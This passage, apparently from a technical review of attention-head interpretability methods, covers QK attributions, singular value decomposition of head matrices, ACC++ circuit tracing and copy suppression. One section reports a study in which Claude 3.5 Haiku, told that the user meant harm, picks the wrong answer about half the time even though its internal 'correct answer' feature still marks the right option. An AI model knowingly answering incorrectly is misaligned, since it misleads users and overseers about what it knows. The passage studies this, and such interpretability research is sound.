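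Kamath and colleagues sort the contributions by size and read the labels. The bias terms can also be informative, since the destination's b, like a query bias, can make a head favor a source feature from any destination. The source's b acts like a key bias, so it has no effect on the attention weights if we ignore normalization and rotary embeddings.

### A rival with the same score

Now add a second source, where R is active at 2 and S at 1. Its score is also 2.0:

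| Pair | First source | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P with R | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| P with S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q with R | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Q with S | 1.2 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

If a head can attend to only two sources and both have a score of 2, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the second source's score were 0, the first would get a weight of 0.88, and if the second's score were 4, the first would get 0.12. The list of feature contributions to the first source's score is the same in all three cases, so it can't explain the weight.

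A feature interaction can add to a source's score and still reduce the attention that source receives. The interaction of P with R adds 1.0 to the first source's score but 2.0 to the rival's. Without it, the scores would be 1.0 and 0, and the first source's weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.73.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They can list the contributions for every source, including the negative ones, but must search for the important rivals by hand. The problem was still open when Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, presented a tool for browsing attention heads. They point out that a head could attend to A when it is present and to B otherwise, by giving A a higher score. Examining one destination and one source at a time would not reveal this rule.

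Franco and colleagues attribute the attention weight instead of the score. They split what earlier components wrote into pieces, using directions from W_QK rather than a trained dictionary. They then estimate each piece's effect on the weight with integrated gradients, a method that adds up an input's effect as the input grows from zero to its actual value. They remove the highest-ranked piece, recompute the weight, and repeat until the weight falls below a cutoff. Because they attribute the weight, a piece counts only if it raises the source token's score relative to other tokens' scores.

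For the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B, this produced circuits with 215 connections on average, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version that used a linear substitute for the softmax. The new version also defines the pieces more narrowly, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from handling the softmax correctly.

### Finding the heads that matter

A large model has many heads, and most of them may have little to do with a given answer. To choose which ones to explain, Kamath and colleagues start from a link between two features, such as "Sally" at one position and "say Sally" at a later one. They calculate how much of the link each head carries, which they call its head loading:

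    head loading = a_s × a_t × (v_t^T W_OV v_s) × attention weight

Here v_s and v_t are the directions of the source and target features, and a_s and a_t are their activations. Because the loading also depends on W_OV, a head with a small attention weight can contribute more to the link than one with a large weight.

The formula works only if a single head carries the information from one feature to the other. When two features are several layers apart, the information could also pass through a chain of heads. With 12 heads in each layer and the option of skipping a layer, there are 13^4 = 28,561 possible routes through four layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and linking only features in adjacent layers. But links through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

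In Haiku, the researchers often found that a fairly small set of heads carried a link, but this may not be typical of other models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a case in GPT-2 where more than forty heads were needed to account for 80 percent of the attribution. In a version of the model with extra training to make its attention sparse, five heads were enough. Across ten prompts, the ordinary model needed 3.4 times as many heads and 16.1 times as many pairs of tokens as the sparse one to reach 90 percent.

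### Aunts and opposites

When a prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku completes it with "Sally". Maps with frozen attention patterns had already shown that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there. The QK attributions suggest that the heads carrying this link attended to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

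To do this, the model first has to mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Earlier heads attended from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, mostly because a "first name" feature at the destination matched a "title preceding a name" feature at the source. Their payload then recorded at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". This is the key-composition of an induction head, except that the earlier head chooses its source at least partly by meaning. Kamath and colleagues did not analyze the role of position, which would matter if the text contained several aunts.

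The researchers tested the explanation by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features from "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The payload was unchanged, so any effect came from routing. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The change had to cover roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated when the first ones stopped attending. When the researchers froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.

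With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the text and "Aunt Mary" at the end, two separate matches drew attention to "Sue":

| | Source: "token after Mary" | Source: "name of aunt/uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| Destination: "Mary" | Strong | Weak |
| Destination: "name of aunt/uncle" | Weak | Strong |

A rank-one table could not have this form. Each of its entries is a number for the row times a number for the column, so two strong entries on the diagonal would require at least one strong entry off the diagonal. The head therefore uses at least two independent directions for this one decision. Kamath and colleagues also saw other contributions, including a bias toward names of any kind, and they describe their account as heavily simplified.

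In another prompt, Haiku has to give the opposite of "petit" ("small") in French and answers "grand" ("big"). The researchers had suspected that certain heads turn a word's meaning into its opposite, but they didn't know what determined when the heads did so. The attributions pointed to features for "opposite" at the destination and for adjectives at the source. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, Haiku began to predict "petit" itself and similar words such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect.

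### Choosing an answer

Haiku also answered a question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that carried the letter "B" to the answer attended to the correct option because a "correct answer" feature was active there. This feature interacted with the destination's bias and with a destination feature that indicates the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads therefore seem to attend to correct answers everywhere, and more strongly when the model is about to choose one. Suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to A or C changed Haiku's choice.

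In the November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues extended this to 129 two-option questions. Before each question, they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer. Haiku then chose the right option only about half the time, even though its "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93 percent of cases.

The attributions showed that the usual positive pair was still present. But a "refuse and redirect" feature at the destination also interacted negatively with "harm detection" features at the sources. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The researchers then changed these features and measured the accuracy:

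| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 100% |
| Harmful statement | 48.1% |
| Harmful statement, "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful statement, "harm detection" added to the wrong option | 81% |

Suppressing "refuse and redirect" only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through routing. The last row shows competition between sources. Adding "harm detection" to the wrong option should lower that option's score, while nothing raised the score of the right one. But suppressing the same feature on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, so this account is incomplete.

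### What stays in the error terms

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues found that the "refuse and redirect" feature also interacted with error terms, and they could not say what those terms represented. For the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the phrase "end of World War 2". Beyond that, the inputs from other tokens passed through error terms, so they could not explain how Haiku recognized the right year.

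SAE errors matter more for scores than for single vectors, because the score multiplies two vectors. Suppose the SAE reproduces 80 percent of the query and 80 percent of the key, and the missing parts point the same way as the rest. Pairs of features then account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the score.

The terms still add up to the exact score because the errors are defined as everything the dictionary missed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about feature maps, which reproduce a model exactly on a fixed prompt because they include error terms. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the named features explain the score. To judge whether they do, we need to know how much of the score comes from pairs of features, and what happens when we change those features.

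### From single examples to general rules

Even a good explanation of several examples may not reveal the general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Haiku that attends from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. The attributions paired a feature for "1" with one for the digits, which suggested that the head would do this for any year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly to the "1" only for years up to 1986.

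For some heads, the features suggest a general description. In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main pair of features matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. Only the routing was approximate, since the payload was an exact copy of the line break, as in an ordinary induction head.

An earlier attempt to describe whole layers included the softmax when training its dictionaries. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argued that much of the variation in attention scores is irrelevant because it occurs in source tokens whose attention weights are almost zero. They therefore trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys to reproduce the attention patterns in three layers of GPT-2 small.

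With 2,400 features in each dictionary and 12 heads, there were about 69 million possible entries. A large entry can be unimportant if its two features are weakly active or never occur in the same text. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore trained a mask to remove as many entries as possible while keeping the attention patterns accurate. The mask left between 25,000 and 51,000 entries.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because 80 to 95 percent of the features in the dictionaries had stopped activating. Among pairs of features that still activated, the mask removed 80 to 90 percent. Some of the remaining pairs made sense, such as a query feature for months paired with a key feature for numbers that could be days. Another query feature was active on many tokens and directed several heads to the marker at the beginning of the text, so whether a head uses an attention sink may depend partly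 on features. But many of the remaining pairs were hard to interpret.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for rules that predict when a head in GPT-2 small will produce a given output feature. The simplest kind resembles the skip-trigrams above. One feature, for example, becomes active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. Other rules depend on competition between sources. One feature usually becomes active at "com" at the end of a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter":

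| Source | Entry in the QK table with "com" | Effect on the output feature |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | +0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The token "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://", whose payload would activate it. Looking only at texts where the feature is active would not reveal this, because they would not contain "twitter". Friedman and colleagues found possible distractors such as this for most of the features they examined. In the first layer, adding distracting words to real texts did lower the activations. They also found features that respond to how often a word occurs, such as one that is more active when "games" appears several times.

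About 100 simple rules describe most of the features well, but the rules work less well in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most with texts that didn't activate it at all. The search assumes that the same source feature attracts attention and supplies the useful payload, which need not be true.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated tables covering every pair of features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B without running the models. They applied a softmax to each row, as if every feature were a separate token competing for attention. They looked for destination features that gave more than 95 percent of this simulated attention to ten source features, and for source features that received a lot of it from several destinations.

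To test the selection, they removed these features while the models processed real text. Removing a selected destination feature typically changed the head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature, depending on the layer and model. For source features, the ratio ranged from 9 to 37. The tables can identify features that influence routing, but they can't predict the attention weights for a text, because each token there has many features and competes for attention only with the other tokens present.

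### Dependence on the dictionary

A different dictionary would divide the same score into different pairs of features. If a larger SAE splits one feature into several narrower ones, the list of contributions changes even though the head does not. Most SAEs are also trained to reproduce the whole residual vector, so their features may capture large components that a head doesn't use, while a small component that it does use ends up in the reconstruction error. Training on attention patterns, as Wynroe and Sharkey did, addresses this second problem, but the pairs still depend on the dictionary.

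Feature names are another source of error. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, often with a language model's help. Liu and Deng object that such names describe where a feature occurs, not what it does. A "correct answer" feature could respond to something that merely accompanies correct answers, and the QK attribution would have the same value either way.

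In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose the feature themselves, so they don't need a trained dictionary. For a head that picks out items of a requested category from a list, they average the products of queries and keys for matching items and subtract the average for the other items. The main directions of the difference show where the head compares categories.

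In Llama 3.1 8B, each of five categories, including fruits and animals, took up a single direction. When Lee and colleagues swapped these parts of two items' keys, much of the attention moved from one item to the other. Some of it stayed, which suggests that the head also responds to features they had not defined.

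## Do a few directions inside a head account for what it does?

Unlike trained dictionaries and hand-picked categories, singular value decomposition (SVD) needs only the head's weights. It writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each with two directions and a strength. If a head relied on only a few of these pieces for a given text, we could describe its behavior without deciding in advance what to look for.

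### Paired directions

For the two matrices of a head, the decomposition is

    W_OV = sum over k of s_k × w_k r_k^T
    W_QK = sum over k of t_k × a_k b_k^T

Each piece of W_OV has a read direction r_k, a write direction w_k and a strength s_k. It measures how far the source vector extends along r_k, multiplies the result by s_k and writes that amount along w_k. Each piece of W_QK has a destination direction a_k, a source direction b_k and a strength t_k, and it adds one term to the score:

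    score = sum over k of t_k × (a_k · x_dest) × (b_k · x_source)

Within each of the four sets, the directions have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The strengths, or singular values, are never negative. If a head has d_head = 64, each of its two matrices has at most 64 pieces. The SVD applies to W_QK and W_OV themselves, so it doesn't depend on how the model divides them into stored factors.

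The toy head's W_QK has one piece, with destination direction (0, 1), source direction (1, 0) and strength ln 8. Its W_OV, which swaps two coordinates, has two pieces of strength 1. One reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1), and the other does the reverse. But we could also split the swap into a piece that reads and writes (1, 1) and a piece that reads (1, −1) and writes (−1, 1), with all four vectors scaled to length one. When strengths are equal, the SVD doesn't determine the directions, and when they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can change the directions a lot.

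### Why a direction need not be a feature

Suppose a head measures how far a source extends along a "France" direction and writes that amount along "Paris", and does the same for "Italy" and "Rome". Let "France" be (1, 0) and "Italy" be (0.8, 0.6), since the two countries have much in common, and let the two outputs be the two coordinates. Then

    W_OV = [ 1    0   ]
           [ 0.8  0.6 ]

and the SVD gives these pieces:

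| Reads | Writes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| France + Italy | Paris + Rome | 1.34 |
| France − Italy | Paris − Rome | 0.45 |

The two pieces add up to W_OV exactly, but neither is one of the two mappings we started with. The SVD's read directions must be perpendicular, and "France" and "Italy" are 37 degrees apart, so the SVD could not return both as read directions.

The pieces also depend on the scale of each coordinate. Rotating the residual stream rotates the directions but doesn't change their strengths, while stretching it unevenly changes both. For example, layer normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before the head reads it. If we halve the gain of the second coordinate and double the weights that read it, the head's output stays the same. But the strongest piece of W_OV now writes almost twice as much "Rome" as "Paris", instead of equal amounts.

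Folding the gains into the weights removes this ambiguity. The SVD still treats all directions of the residual stream as equally important, although real residual vectors vary far more along some than along others. A large singular value means a head would respond strongly to a direction, but that direction may rarely be active.

### Reading the payload directions

The first results on language models were encouraging but uneven. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black reported that the write directions of OV matrices often have a readable meaning when compared with token embeddings (described in *Traveling Words*, Molina, 2023). In some heads, most directions concerned one topic.

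Molina examined both the read and the write directions in three layers of the smallest GPT-2. No head in the first layer had an interpretable pattern. One head in the sixth layer did, with terms from politics and chemistry, as did nine of the twelve heads in the last layer. One of those nine had a pattern of jobs and industries, pairing "Dairy" with "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture) and "trading" with "Sales". Others had patterns related to places, gender or punctuation.

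The last layer has an advantage in this test because it writes almost directly to the logits. The failure in the first layer is more surprising, since that layer reads raw embeddings. When Molina passed whole words through the same first-layer matrices, most heads returned the word they received, such as "life" for "life". A head that copies all words about equally well would have many similar singular values, so the directions given by the SVD would be nearly arbitrary. That may be why heads with a clear function had no readable directions.

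The QK matrices were harder to read. A few pairs in the first layer made sense, such as "self", "class" and "import" with "Python". In the last layer, the destination directions had the same topics as the OV matrices, but Molina found no clear pattern in the source directions.

Matching a direction to its nearest words can also miss part of its meaning. If a direction represents a red apple and the list of concepts contains only "red" and "apple", the nearest match captures only one of the two. *From Weights to Concepts* therefore describes each write direction in CLIP's image model as a weighted sum of several concepts, using only positive weights. It adds concepts one at a time, favoring those that explain the remaining part of the direction and those that resemble the concepts already chosen. One direction was described by "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Another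 combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so it seems to represent pairs.

Even 50 concepts did not fully reproduce every direction. But replacing the last layer's write directions with reconstructions from these concepts hardly affected how well CLIP classified images, so most of what the concepts missed was unimportant for that task.

Edits provide a stronger test. CLIP often misclassifies birds shown against an unusual background, such as a water bird on land. *From Weights to Concepts* set the strengths of background-related directions to zero and measured accuracy, including accuracy on the group of images the model handled worst:

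| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The labels clearly identified something the model used, but removing whole heads achieved most of the same gain. Other edits helped less, and strengthening directions relevant to a task improved accuracy by at most one percentage point on three other datasets. CLIP is an unusually favorable case, because its text model places written concepts in the same space as images. The study covered only the last four layers of the image model.

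In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) decomposed both matrices of every head in Llama 3.2 1B. For each direction in the three strongest pieces, a language model read texts that activated it and wrote a description. The researchers then scored how well the description predicted which other texts would activate that direction.

One head in the middle of the model had a QK piece that paired festival words at the destination with months, holidays and seasonal events at the source. Two of its read directions in the OV matrix concerned Christmas and Halloween. In one text, "pumpkin" attended to an earlier "Halloween", and the head would then carry information about Halloween to "pumpkin". Setting the strength of the festival QK piece to zero weakened this attention. The strongest QK piece in the same head was unrelated to holidays,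 with a destination direction that responded to phrases such as "from" followed by a place.

The descriptions of the holiday directions scored between 0.93 and 1.00, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. Many of the singular directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues warn against relying on such scores, since earlier work obtained plausible descriptions even for random directions. The ablation is better evidence, but only about the pieces that the researchers removed.

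Some directions may also respond to something more general than a topic. Cho and colleagues measured how much each of 800 words changed the model's answers to 150 questions. Words with a larger effect, such as the names of famous people, tended to extend further along the heads' strongest source and read directions.

### How many directions one score uses

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) studied how many pieces of W_QK contribute to a particular attention score, using the two-name IOI task in GPT-2 small.

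Franco and Crovella separated important contributions from noise by discarding the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. If the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, the last four sum to zero and are discarded, and the remaining two add up to the full score of 9. This usually left 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often just two or three. The number kept depends on the rule, which they say may keep too many terms. It was also small on ordinary text unrelated to the task.

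The pieces that remained fit what these heads do. In the table, "4.11" means head 11 in layer 4, counting both from zero.

| Head | Role in the task | Pieces used |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | Mainly one |
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | About six, used consistently |
| 9.9 | Copies the answer | A larger set, with some recurring |
| 3.0 | Finds an earlier copy of the same token | A broad set |

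A head that attends one position back may need to compare only one property. A head that detects identical tokens has to compare almost everything about them, so a small set of directions can't describe it.

The QK matrices themselves have many strong pieces, but the scores are sparse because, on a given text, the two input vectors line up with only some of those pieces. This result differs from Molina's, which concerned the weights alone. The two studies also decomposed different matrices, because Franco and Crovella first folded the normalization gains into the weights, while Molina applied them to the embeddings.

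An observation by Franco and Crovella suggests why singular directions might match something the model has learned. Among all single pieces of a given strength, the one that gives a particular pair of vectors the highest score has those vectors as its directions. Training might therefore build one piece for each pair that a head has to match. The singular directions would match these vectors exactly only if the vectors on each side were perpendicular. If they were nearly perpendicular, each feature would be spread over a few singular directions. With features as close as "France" and "Italy" in the example above, the match would fail.

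The few selected directions also help identify which earlier heads matter to a later one. When Franco and Crovella measured how much every earlier head contributed to the score of a name-copying head, many seemed to matter. When they counted only contributions along the selected directions, head 8.6 stood out, which agrees with the path patching described above. Removing contributions along these directions usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening them made it better. These edits typically changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1 percent, so a very small part of the vector can have a large effect on the answer.

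The resulting map only partly matched the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. Even after the researchers limited the map to the most frequent connections, only 52 percent of its heads belonged to that circuit, and it included 69 percent of the circuit's heads. Some of the disagreement could come from heads that the earlier study missed, and some could be error.

### ACC++

In 2025, the same two researchers developed this approach into attention-causal communication (ACC), which searches for the contributions that cause a head to attend to a token. Its successor is ACC++, the circuit-tracing method of Franco and colleagues, which has four steps:

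1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with a high attention weight.
2. Split the destination's residual vector into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's destination directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates with integrated gradients and remove them in order, as described above.

For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, this gives about 9,200 candidates. The method then does the same with the source directions, removing a candidate from all source positions at once. To build a circuit, it starts from the components that directly affect the answer and repeats the search for each head it finds.

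ACC++ combines directions with components, which ACC searched for separately, and uses the true softmax. At each stage of the integrated-gradients calculation, the effect of a candidate on the attention weight is proportional to

    weight × (what it adds to the chosen source's score
              − weighted average of what it adds to all sources' scores)

where the weights are the head's attention weights at that stage.

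The drop in the average number of connections, already mentioned for Gemma-2 2B, also occurred in other models and tasks:

| Task | Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| Choosing a larger number | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |

Most signals used only one singular direction. ACC++ matched previously published circuits about as well as ACC did, so the missing connections were apparently not the ones that other methods rank as important.

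A small circuit is easier to study but may be incomplete. Removing the selected signals stops the head from attending to the token, but those signals alone may not be enough to produce the attention, and removing a different set might also stop it. The method may also miss the smallest set, because it doesn't re-rank the candidates as it removes them.

For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the map for Gemma-2 2B includes a signal that the MLP in layer 17 writes at "is". This signal makes a head in the next layer attend to "Dallas", and the head's payload promotes "Austin". A language model described the signal as being about geographic associations. ACC++ doesn't trace the inputs of MLP layers, so it can't show why the MLP wrote this signal.

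To find out how many signals have a clear meaning, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the 40 pairs of tokens that activated it most. A language-model judge was then given 20 of these pairs mixed with 20 random ones and decided which fit the description. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the top pairs significantly more often than the random pairs.

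| Model | Signals | Interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and SAE features reached 0.76 in earlier work. The test is lenient, because a vague description can pass if it fits the top pairs somewhat better than random text. Franco and colleagues intended it only to separate signals from noise. Even so, more than two thirds of the signals in the largest model failed. Three models are too few to establish a trend with model size, and some failures may come from the describer rather than the signals.

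The descriptions did help explain how GPT-2 small handles two versions of the IOI task, one where the answer is the second name and one where it is the first. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, this signal would point to the wrong person, and head 9.9 receives more general signals about repeated and parallel structure.

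The head copies the correct name in both cases, but for different reasons. A circuit diagram that showed only heads would not show this difference. Pythia-160M was less sensitive than GPT-2 to the order of the names and more sensitive to the wording of the sentence, so not all models solve the task the way GPT-2 does.

### Learning which directions to keep

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, selected directions by their effect on the model's final predictions instead of on one attention weight. They decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into directions and multiplied each direction's strength by an adjustable number between zero and one. They trained these numbers to keep the predictions close to the original while switching off as many directions as possible. In the OV and MLP matrices, they replaced whatever this removed with activity from a slightly altered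 prompt.

On the IOI task, about 9 percent of the directions reproduced 77 percent of the model's predictions, and accuracy fell from 79 to 70 percent. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 3 percent of the directions reproduced 86 percent of the predictions. On a task about choosing a larger number, 5 percent of the directions reproduced only 33 percent, although a different prediction may still be correct because many numbers qualify. The learned selection stayed closer to the original predictions than the same number of strongest or random directions did, which is further evidence that a large singular value doesn't make a direction important for a task.

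The researchers then examined head 9.6, one of the heads that copy names in the IOI task. They describe three functions:

| Singular direction | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 25 times as large for the first token as for later ones |
| 7 | Positive for names, negative for words such as "went" and "gave" |
| 28 | High for names, and often higher at their first mention |

The response to the first token may be related to its role as an attention sink, which would make it separate from copying names. It is less clear that directions 7 and 28 have different functions, because both respond to names. A single feature that isn't aligned with any singular direction would show up in several, as "France" did in the example above.

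Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that singular directions are not guaranteed to have separate functions. Their mask can switch directions on and off but can't rotate them, so it would not find a feature that lies between two of them. They also say they have not established the causal role of each direction.

### Starting from a feature instead

The contrastive method of Lee and colleagues applies the SVD to data rather than weights. It averages the matrix query × key^T over pairs that match in a chosen feature and over other pairs, then takes the difference. If everything except the feature is the same in both averages, the rest cancels. The SVD of the difference then gives the directions along which queries and keys represent the feature. The method estimates the feature's rank as the number of directions needed to account for 99 percent of the sum of squared strengths.

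Lee and colleagues tested this on single heads trained to find one item among 16. Each item had two hidden properties, and each property could vary in several independent ways. When the head dimension was large enough to hold both properties, the method recovered the correct number of directions for each. Swapping the recovered parts of two items' keys moved all the attention from one item to the other.

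When the two properties together needed more directions than the head had, the method gave wrong ranks. The head represented both properties in overlapping directions, a case of the superposition described earlier for features. Most of these heads still solved the task with 99 percent accuracy, so good performance is not evidence that the features inside a head can be separated this way.

Even when there was enough room, the heads treated the independent parts of each property separately, although the researchers had defined the property as a single feature. The method finds the directions for whatever contrast a researcher chooses, which may not be the unit the head uses.

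In Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues also studied prompts that place nine objects in labeled boxes and then ask where one of them is. A head can find the box for "jam" by the word itself or by order, for example by attending to the second box if the jam was the second object. The features needed different numbers of directions:

| Feature | Directions |
|---|---|
| Each category, such as fruits or animals | 1 |
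| Order of the object | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the object | Usually 9 or 10 |

Describing one direction at a time would therefore work for a category but split an object's identity into about ten parts. Swapping either the order part or the identity part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Order and identity are both important, but these heads also respond to something else.

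The same directions can divide an attention score into a part from order, a part from identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order part raised the score of a wrong box, which the final attention weights would not have shown. But the directions for the two features can overlap, and the method assigns any shared part to whichever feature it removes first. Lee and colleagues removed order first because it has fewer directions.

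Unlike the SVD of W_QK, this method works with queries and keys separately. Rescaling the queries and compensating in the keys doesn't change the model's behavior or the exact rank of the difference, but it can change how many directions are needed to reach 99 percent and which part of a key the researchers exchange. Rotary embeddings allow fewer such rescalings, but they still allow some.

Lee and colleagues suggest an automatic search for features as the next step, but they expect its results to be hard to interpret. Two components could make a head attend to the same token, so the attention pattern alone would not show how the components differ.

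## Does one head do one job?

Researchers usually name an attention head after the task in which they found it. The name can mislead if the head does unrelated things in other texts, or if the task is only one case of a broader job. Kamath and colleagues note that the labels in their diagrams describe a head's role on a single prompt, which they don't expect to be its only role. Cho and colleagues object to this naming practice, arguing that it produces an ever-longer list of head types without showing how they are related, and that it works poorly for heads with several meanings.

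An early example comes from *Successor Heads* (2023), which describes heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". The researchers took 128 random passages from The Pile, a large collection of text, and looked for places where the successor head of Pythia-1.4B helped predict the next token. They found four distinct behaviors, so they called the head "interpretably polysemantic", where "polysemantic" means that one head carries out several unrelated behaviors.

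### Answer letters in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions. Several heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct option and raise that letter's logit. The researchers called them "correct letter" heads.

For each of these heads, they collected the queries at the last token and the keys at the four letters, subtracted the averages, and applied SVD. They could reduce the queries and keys to three directions without making the heads less effective. This is partly expected, because the keys formed one cluster per letter, and four points measured from their average always fit in three dimensions.

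Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these directions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item". They tested the guess by changing the prompts:

| Change | Result with three directions |
|---|---|
| Other separators, or no introduction | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | Only a third to a half of the loss (prediction error) recovered |
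| Numbers instead of letters | No apparent contribution from the heads, and Chinchilla did poorly |

The directions therefore partly represent list position and are partly specific to the usual letters. In the last case, the heads put almost no attention on the numbers, although the payloads there seemed intact. This suggests that the routing failed.

Lieberum and colleagues also described the heads' operation as a short program that works out which item is correct, finds the label at that place in the list, and raises its logit. When the labels were random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but didn't extend as far along them. The program can't represent this difference, so we couldn't use it to predict what the heads do with a list labeled 1, 2, C, D. The study also gives no evidence about what these heads do in ordinary text.

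### Copy suppression

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small had puzzled researchers because it lowers the logit of the correct name in the IOI task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that this is one case of what the head does throughout ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

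The researchers read both factors from the weights, using the first MLP layer's output in place of raw embeddings. In the OV table, 84.7 percent of tokens were among the ten outputs they suppressed most. For the QK table, the researchers put the unembedding direction of a predicted token at the destination, because the head should respond to what the model is about to output. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, the highest-scoring source was the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker with embeddings on both sides, so the head isn't simply attending to copies of the current token.

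They then checked how much of the head's behavior this explains on OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They removed everything from the head except copy suppression, in two steps:

1. Keep only the part of each payload that lowers the logit of the source token itself.
2. Keep the payloads of the 5 percent of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the destination, and replace the others with averages.

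The share of the effect that survives is

    effect explained = 1 − (change in predictions with the reduced head
                            / change in predictions with the head removed)

where "removed" means that the head's direct contribution to the logits is replaced by its average.

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Payload only (step 1) | 81.1% |
| Routing only (step 2) | 95.2% |
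| Both | 76.9% |

In the one percent of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, the two restrictions together preserved 88.1 percent of the effect.

The routing figure needs careful interpretation because the tokens that step 2 allows to contribute keep the attention weights the real head gave them. The description therefore predicts which tokens the head will suppress, but not how strongly. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when or how much the head acts.

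Their account also helps explain why removing the name movers did so little damage in the IOI task. Once no head copies the name, the suppressing heads have less to suppress. This head and a similar one in the last layer accounted for 39 percent of the compensation for the removed name movers.

### Inexact induction

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study heads across a broad sample of text instead of one task. A user can browse the texts where a head attends most strongly, plot its activations, and calculate which features explain its routing and payload. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Luger and colleagues describe four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

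The clearest example is the rhyming head described above. Its routing matches sounds, and its payload just copies. Other induction heads in the model match words across languages, words with their opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

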